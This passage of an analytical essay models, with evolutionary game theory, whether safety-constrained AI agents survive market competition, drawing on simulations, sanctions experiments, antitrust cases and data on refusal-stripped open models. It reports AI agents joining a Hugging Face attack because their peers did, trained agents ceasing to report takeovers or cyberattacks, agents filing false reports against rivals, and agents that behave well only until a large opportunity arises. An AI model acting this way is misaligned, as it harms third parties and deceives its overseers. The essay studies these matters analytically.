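and a single norm enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability

((1 − g)/(2 − g))^(N−1).

With ten farms and g = 0.5, the probability of a selfish takeover is 2.6% and that of a takeover by norm enforcers is 0.005%, so a selfish takeover is 512 times as likely. If mutations are very rare and equally common in both directions, norm enforcers make up the population only about 0.2% of the time.

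This result concerns the very long run. With 100 farms, a single selfish agent's chance of taking over is about four in a billion billion, so a large population of norm enforcers with rare mutations could outlast any real market. A takeover is much more likely when mutations are frequent, because many agents can drop the rule at about the same time.

Chassang's remedy is the pragmatic norm enforcer, which shares and enforces only when its own type is common enough. At g = 0.5, it shares nothing until its type makes up at least two thirds of the population. With this rule, it never grows more slowly than a selfish agent. Under the same assumptions about mutation, pragmatic enforcers make up the whole population at least half of the time. While pragmatic enforcers are in the minority, however, humans get nothing from them.

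### A hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang also simulated the game with written rules and had an OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, make every decision. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced in every round. Each farm had ten slots for rules, which were also its only memory, so promises to humans took up slots that could have held notes on which seeds grew best. The model revised every farm's rules after each round. In a quarter of the farms, it first rewrote one randomly chosen slot from scratch.

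In all four versions of the starting rules, farms were supposed to give humans at least half of their beer. The pragmatic version lowered this minimum to 30% when a partner didn't promise to share, and relaxed its trading restrictions when average giving fell below 40%. The table shows averages over ten runs of each version.

| Starting rules | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
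|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than simple enforcers did, but they lost almost a quarter of their trades, so humans received about the same amount of beer. Pragmatic enforcers lost just as many trades and gave humans 25% more than norm enforcers did, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

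Giving declined under all four sets of rules. In the last 20 rounds, it averaged about 6% under the first three. Farms also kept refusing many trades after they had stopped giving much, so enforcement was still preventing trades after its benefit had ended.

Selection may not have caused most of this decline. The model rewrote one slot in a quarter of the farms each round, so a sharing rule in one of a farm's ten slots had a 2.5% chance of being rewritten each round. If a farm gave nothing after losing this rule, and every farm was equally likely to expand, giving would average about 18% over the whole run and 5% in the last 20 rounds, close to the altruists' results. The real revisions were more complicated, but a control in which farms expanded at random would show how much of the decline came from rewriting alone.

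The ranking of the rules looks more reliable than the cause of the decline. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the shares were 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%. A single run with another OpenAI model gave the same order. But simple enforcers gave more than norm enforcers when Chassang changed how the rewriting worked.

### Hidden rules, large firms and collusion

Exclusion works only if a defector loses more from it than everyone else loses from the constraint. Suppose norm enforcers recognise a rare selfish agent in a fraction q of meetings. The selfish agent trades in the rest and invests 1 − q, while the enforcers invest 1 − g. They therefore keep it out only if q is greater than g. At g = 0.5, they must recognise it in more than half of meetings. At a tax of 3.6%, about one meeting in 27 is enough. If they also wrongly refused a tenth of their trades with each other, the threshold at that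 tax would rise to more than 13% of meetings.

In the simulation with gpt-6-luna, farms could read their partners' actual rules. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, but Chassang notes that outsiders can't easily check whether Claude applies it to every important decision. They might judge an agent by its past conduct instead, but this would miss an agent that behaves well only until a large opportunity arises.

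Exclusion also works only if agents need one another. A firm that grew both barley and hops could ignore a boycott. If it could make 60% as much beer alone as with partners, exclusion would fail at g = 0.5, because norm enforcers invest only 50%, but would still work at a tax of 3.6%. Chassang accepts that this kind of discipline cannot succeed if production becomes heavily concentrated.

Collusion could defeat even a recursive rule. If a third of the agents agreed to stop sharing at once, they could trade with one another and would already be at the tipping point. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that agents can influence each other in this way. Chassang quotes one agent that recognised that the attack was outside its task but decided to continue because its peers were doing it. Another called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused.

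An agent that refuses to do harm doesn't necessarily stop others from doing it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to run organisations of up to nine agents, with rewards that depended on the agents' joint result. The agents almost always refused to do harm, but as training went on, they became less likely to report a takeover or a cyberattack to humans. The researchers suspect this was because training never rewarded such reports, though they haven't tested that explanation. An agent that behaves well but doesn't report others is a second-order free rider, like the altruist who trades with everyone.

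*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that platforms respond to collusion in steps, first limiting an agent to closely watched, low-value dealings and then suspending it. This could work on a platform whose owner is outside the group of agents, but it makes the owner the enforcer.

### How language models use sanctions

In experiments, language models often punish much less than people do, or punish with worse results. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game in which each could give up to 20 tokens to a common pool. Agents could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave another agent one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away.

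In the original human experiment, people gave 18.3 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times for every reward. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens but punished about once for every 17 rewards, and GPT-4o gave 13.7 and never punished. These two models cooperated without much enforcement, so the results don't show that they could resist a committed defector. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average and contributed a quarter of its tokens or less 69% of the time.

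Punishment can reduce cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that the option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine open models for which a comparison was possible. The largest fall was 53% of what an agent could give. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent most on punishment, and did not change in the two that never punished.

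One reason may be that there was little defection to correct, and punishing an agent that already contributes can only do damage. Without punishment, seven of eleven models gave more in the last round than in the first, while people's contributions usually decline. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) likewise found that contributions by Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose.

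Agents that compete for customers have a stronger reason to punish others, but not necessarily defectors. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, put equal numbers of good and bad agents into simulated markets and let them report one another for breaking the rules. Some of the bad agents were models the researchers had trained on bad medical advice and insecure code, neither related to the markets.

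When every report led to removal, these agents filed false reports against their competitors. In social-media marketing and in a contest between chatbots, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In a fishing game, where overfishing hurt everyone, the same agents mostly reported real offenders. Removing a rival gives the reporter a private benefit, which largely solves second-order free riding, but the benefit is just as large when the rival is honest.

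The most reliable remedy they tested gives each agent a reputation for accurate reporting. After v accurate and f false reports, with a penalty factor of 3, the reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

A new agent starts with a reputation of two thirds. One false report lowers it to one third, and the agent needs six accurate reports to recover. After two false reports it needs 18. Reports by agents with poor reputations count for less when the system decides whether to investigate. This method came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of market and type of bad agent. Removing every agent that filed a false report sometimes worked better, but in one case it did worse than chance, because honest agents also make mistakes.

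Successful agents could not multiply in any of these three experiments with sanctions. The experiments show how particular models behave when they can punish, but not whether punishers would gain market share. A combined test would add the reputation system to Chassang's farms, allow agents to hide their rules, and include a control with random expansion.

### When competitors act together

Firms that want to punish defectors face a legal obstacle that farming agents don't. American antitrust law generally lets a company decide alone how fast to develop a product and whom to deal with, but it restricts agreements between competitors. Good intentions don't necessarily make such an agreement legal. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copied designs. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the boycott, even though the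 designers argued that copying was itself wrongful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Court rejected that defence.

This complicates Chassang's solution. A developer can probably refuse on its own to deal with careless companies, but that rule breaks down if nobody punishes those who keep dealing with them. The recursive rule addresses this by having everyone boycott anyone who won't join the boycott. Among competing companies, that would look much more like an illegal agreement. The mutual safety pledges in the race models raise the same problem because they take effect only when rivals agree.

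On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so made subscriptions less valuable. According to the Associated Press, the complaint dates most of the alleged coordination to 12 September. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

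The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their complaint argues that companies can act responsibly in a competitive market. This is plausible for safety measures that customers value, but in the race models, a developer that slows down alone can lose the whole prize.

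Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem. In the essay, he asked the US government to mediate or "at least enable" discussions between laboratories, and he wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for them. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts on this question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

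Guidance from competition regulators could make it legally safer for developers to share test results or warn one another about dangerous behaviour, both of which restrict competition much less than an agreement to slow down. It would offer less protection for joint sanctions against a defector. Regulators can say which agreements they don't plan to challenge, but customers or the excluded company could still sue.

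## Separate markets and lasting coexistence

Even if neither regulators nor competitors punish defectors enough to offset the alignment tax, constrained agents may survive because customers want different things. A bank may insist on an agent that asks before it moves money, while a novelist may want one that never refuses to write a violent scene.

If two species depend on the same limited resource in the same way, even a slight advantage lets one eventually replace the other, which biologists call competitive exclusion. For AI agents the limited resource is customers, and by the odds rule any constant disadvantage makes constrained agents shrink towards zero. Species that use different resources can coexist, because each competes mainly with its own kind and has less room to grow as it becomes common. Buyers who compare the agents afresh for each purchase similarly help both kinds of agent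 coexist.

### Levene's model with two markets

In 1953, the geneticist Howard Levene showed how varied habitats can preserve two types in one population. *Long-term adaptive diversity in Levene-type models* (Kisdi, 2001) presents a version of his model for organisms that carry a single copy of each gene. This version suits AI agents because a new agent takes its rules from one predecessor.

Let market 1 hold a fixed fraction c₁ of all agents and market 2 the remaining fraction, c₂. Let w₁ and w₂ be the constrained agents' fitness in each market relative to the unconstrained agents', so that w is 1 − s. Each period, developers offer the same mix in both markets, with a share x constrained, and customers then choose. In market 1, the constrained share becomes w₁x/(w₁x + 1 − x), and market 2 works the same way. The overall share is the average of the two, weighted by market size:

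next x = c₁w₁x/(w₁x + 1 − x) + c₂w₂x/(w₂x + 1 − x).

Both types persist if each gains share when it is rare. When constrained agents are rare, both denominators are close to 1, so next x is about (c₁w₁ + c₂w₂)x. Constrained agents therefore gain if

c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ > 1.

When unconstrained agents are rare, call their share y. In market 1 it becomes y/(w₁(1 − y) + y), which is close to y/w₁. They gain if

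c₁/w₁ + c₂/w₂ > 1.

So the size-weighted average of w must exceed 1, and so must the same average of 1/w.

Suppose the markets are equal in size and the constrained agents' relative fitness is 1.2 in the first and 0.85 in the second. The average of w is 1.025 and the average of 1/w is about 1.005, so both types persist. The constrained share stops changing when its gain in the first market equals its loss in the second:

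0.2/(1 + 0.2x) = 0.15/(1 − 0.15x).

The solution is x = 5/6, or about 83%.

### How narrow the range is

If the second figure falls from 0.85 to 0.80, constrained agents disappear.

| Relative fitness in market 2 | Where the constrained share settles |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 83% |
| 0.84 | 63% |
| 0.82 | 28% |
| 0.80 | 0% |

At 0.80 the average of w is exactly 1, so the first condition narrowly fails. Kisdi's appendix settles such ties by checking whether the rare type grows at a small positive share. Here constrained agents multiply by about 1 − 0.04x per period, so they always shrink, but ever more slowly. They would fall from 83% to 10% in a little over 300 periods and take about 2,600 to reach 1%, though in practice something else would probably change first.

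Both types last only while the relative fitness of constrained agents in the second market is between 0.80 and about 0.857. A regulator could exploit this sensitivity. A fine or subsidy that raised their relative fitness there from 0.80 to 0.86 would change the long-run outcome from no constrained agents to only constrained agents, as long as a few remained when it took effect. A small change in prices could just as easily have the opposite effect.

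Coexistence depends as much on market sizes. If one type's relative fitness is 1.2 in the first market and 0.85 in the second, both types persist only if the first market has between 43% and 51% of all agents. Maynard Smith and Hoekstra (1980), in *Polymorphism in a varied environment*, found similarly narrow limits in a range of biological models. When each type has a 10% advantage in its own habitat, both persist only if the first type's habitat makes up between 50% and 55% of the total. When the advantage is 1%, the range shrinks to between 50% and 50.5%. They concluded that different habitats alone rarely preserve two types unless selection is strong.

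Strong selection is possible in AI markets. If constrained agents were twice as fit as unconstrained ones in the first market and half as fit in the second, both types would persist as long as the first market made up between a third and two thirds of the total. If a law kept unconstrained agents out of the first market, constrained agents could survive there no matter how small it was.

### Growth, profits and specialists

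Levene's model holds market sizes fixed, but AI markets grow at different rates. Suppose two markets start at equal size, and constrained agents have a relative fitness of 1.2 in the first and 0.85 in the second. If the second market grows 5% faster per period, the first is below 43% of the total after six periods, and from then on constrained agents are heading for extinction. If the first market grows 5% faster instead, unconstrained agents start heading for extinction after two periods.

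Profits from one market can also pay for expansion in the other. If developers pool their earnings and grow in proportion to their total success, the markets no longer limit each type separately. The odds of constrained agents then multiply each period by the plain average of w:

new odds = old odds × (c₁w₁ + c₂w₂).

This is constant selection again, so one type replaces the other unless the average is exactly 1. Maynard Smith and Hoekstra trace this result to a 1955 model by the geneticist Everett Dempster. With 1.2 and 0.85, the odds grow by 2.5% per period until unconstrained agents are gone, while with 1.2 and 0.75, they fall by 2.5% per period until constrained agents are gone. A developer that used its income from companion apps to sell cheap coding agents could therefore push constrained rivals out of the coding market, even though customers there prefer constrained agents.

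Specialisation has the opposite effect. In Levene's model, every developer offers its agents everywhere, but a company that sells to banks this year will probably sell to banks next year. Suppose nine tenths of the agents on offer in each market come from sellers already active there, and the rest from a common pool. Even if the relative fitness of constrained agents is 1.2 in the first market and 0.80 in the second, rare constrained agents multiply by at least 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, in the first. Rare unconstrained agents multiply by at least 0.9/0.80, or about 1.13, in the second. Both types therefore persist whatever the sizes of the markets. Maynard Smith and Hoekstra also note that coexistence is easier when individuals seek out the habitat that suits them.

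The overall share of constrained agents then roughly follows the size of their market. If that market shrinks to a tenth of the total, constrained agents survive as a small minority.

### Who uses which models

Usage data show that customers use different models for different tasks. In *State of AI*, whose data run to November 2025, programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's Claude models. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek use. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, handled about a third of all traffic by late 2025, and about 52% of that traffic was roleplay.

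The sorting became stronger during 2025. Proprietary models handled roughly 70% of roleplay in May but 42% by late in the year, so the odds in favour of open models more than tripled in about six months. *State of AI* suggests that looser content filters contributed to this shift. Proprietary models kept most of the programming work. This pattern fits two markets, with w above 1 in one and below 1 in the other.

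An open model isn't necessarily unconstrained, and price also attracts people to open models. Programming made up 40–60% of the use of Alibaba's Qwen models, which are open. Adult material was 15.4% of roleplay traffic. If the proportion was the same on open models, adult roleplay on them made up less than 3% of all traffic. A year of growth can't show that the open models' one-third share is an equilibrium, as the study calls it. A fall in that share followed by a recovery would be better evidence.

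There is less evidence about regulated businesses. Finance and health were small categories on OpenRouter, the marketplace that supplied the data, but customers paid more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens for them. *State of AI* attributes this to demand for accuracy and reliability. Banks and hospitals would pay for those qualities with or without safety rules, so the figures are better evidence of a separate professional market than of a separate market for constrained AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that one very large buyer wanted fewer constraints, but many Pentagon contractors also buy AI for civilian work, so the defence and civilian markets overlap.

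### Models modified to refuse less

Some open-weight models circulate in versions that third parties have modified to refuse fewer requests. These versions are the clearest case of unconstrained agents with their own market, although counts of them differ widely.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such modified models among more than 700,000, or about 1.7%. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 on the same platform, with 43.1 million downloads in total. The platform hosted more than two million models by then, so the modified ones made up about 0.4%. Some of the 8,608 may be ordinary models, because the search keywords included "roleplay".

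NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that the platform listed more than 6,000 models modified in one particular way, up from about 600 in 2024. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), people published about 89 new original versions a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, after the work had become much easier. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies. It classified them with a language model and didn't check the results against human judgments.

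The number of models is a poor measure of how many people use them. One popular ordinary model had 38.4 million downloads when Sokhansanj collected the data, almost as many as all the modified models in that count combined. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, since one person may download the same model repeatedly and another may run a single copy for years. In October 2025, only one of the 529 models available through OpenRouter was modified. Most customers who could choose freely between hosted models were evidently choosing unmodified ones, though people who want a modified model may prefer to run it privately.

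10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended modified models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, with both lawful and harmful potential uses. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the surge in new models, so ease of use probably mattered more than the supply of models.

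Legitimate demand exists as well. People interviewed by NPR mentioned cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. This makes the market more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on criminals alone.

### A split inside one model family

A developer can serve more than one market by selling the same model with different constraints to different customers, and in Levene's model this is a large advantage.

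Return to the example in which constrained agents settle at 83%. A switchable agent would follow the constraint in the first market and drop it in the second, so its relative fitness would be 1.2 and 1. When it is rare, its growth factor is

0.5 × 1.2/1.167 + 0.5 × 1/0.875 ≈ 1.086,

where 1.167 and 0.875 are the average fitness of the existing agents in each market. It would gain 8.6% per period, and could bear extra costs of up to about 8% and still spread.

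Before the switchable agent arrived, 81% of agents in the second market followed the constraint even though customers there disliked it, because developers kept offering the same mix everywhere. After the switchable agent took over, no agents in that market would follow the constraint, and the overall share that did would fall from 83% to 50%. The developer could still truthfully say that its model supports every safety rule its customers want.

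A fixed compromise between two specialists might also replace them both. Kisdi showed that this depends on how much the intermediate type sacrifices. It can replace the specialists if it does better than their average in both markets, but they can persist if it does worse. A bank that needs a complete record of an agent's actions gains little from an agent that records half of them, so a compromise would probably fail in that case.

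OpenAI already divides its customers by age. It automatically moves people to a stricter version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to its August 2026 publication *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. This version restricts romantic and sexual chats and content about suicide and self-harm, Ortutay (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*. Ortutay also cites a 2025 survey in which more than 70% of American teenagers had used chatbots for companionship. Some of them may move to a less restricted companion app, where OpenAI's restrictions would not protect them.

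OpenAI has been slower to loosen the rules for adults. It had considered allowing erotic content for users whose age it could verify, but Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the company had repeatedly postponed the feature and set no launch date. Smaller sellers have gone further. 10a Labs describes one that offers 144 models, some mainstream and others modified to refuse less.

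Dividing customers between versions also puts some of them in the wrong one. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the system recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. The strict version then has 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of its users face restrictions meant for teenagers, while ten teenagers use the adult version. Missing a teenager can lead to expensive lawsuits, as Character.AI found. A scandal involving one version can also damage the reputation of the developer's other versions, so a well-known developer has more reason for caution than an obscure one.

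### Whether coexistence protects anyone

Coexistence benefits customers who choose constrained agents if the constraint protects the buyer, because they have that protection whatever other people use. Sales of constrained agents also keep their developers in business and support the staff and methods that safety work needs. A government that wants to make a constraint compulsory can then point to products that already have it and still sell. Without such products, companies could argue that the rule was impractical, and lawmakers would find that claim harder to disprove.

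Some people also value unconstrained models. The maker of a program that removes refusals from AI models told NPR that a very small number of companies now decide what is acceptable. He argued that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, they could entrench their power permanently. This is a serious argument against a monopoly on such models, but other users may still do harm with them.

That harm doesn't depend much on market share. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on 50 unsafe requests and found that they complied, at least partly, 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Suppose modified models have 1% of the market and people make 1,000 unsafe requests. If the requests are spread evenly across the market, models comply with about 198 of them, only slightly more than the 192 expected if every model were unmodified. If everyone with an unsafe request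 goes to a modified model, models comply with about 800, even if modified models have only 0.1% of the market.

Coexistence is most secure when every customer uses the kind of agent they prefer, but this sorting also makes outsiders less safe, because it sends the most dangerous requests to the agents least likely to refuse them. In the less stable version of Levene's model, where developers offer the same mix everywhere, many people who would prefer an unconstrained agent end up with a constrained one.

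The number of unconstrained agents can also grow while their share of the market stays constant. Suppose 5% of a million agents are unconstrained, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 39%. If the market grows tenfold and constrained agents keep their 95% share, the chance rises to more than 99%.

Customers in the constrained market also can't be expected to pay for protecting third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people shown in sexual images made without their consent. Governments could act directly on the unconstrained market, but copies of models are hard to recall. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each original modified model 2.4 times on average, so deleting the original usually leaves the copies in circulation.

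Constraints on the most capable models can still delay misuse. NPR cites the same safety report's estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best proprietary ones. If a leading developer refuses to help with a new kind of cyberattack, it may be several months before an open model can provide the same help, and software companies can use the leading models during that time to find and repair weaknesses in their software. The delay helps much less when someone's face appears in a fake sexual image, because there is nothing comparable to repair in advance.
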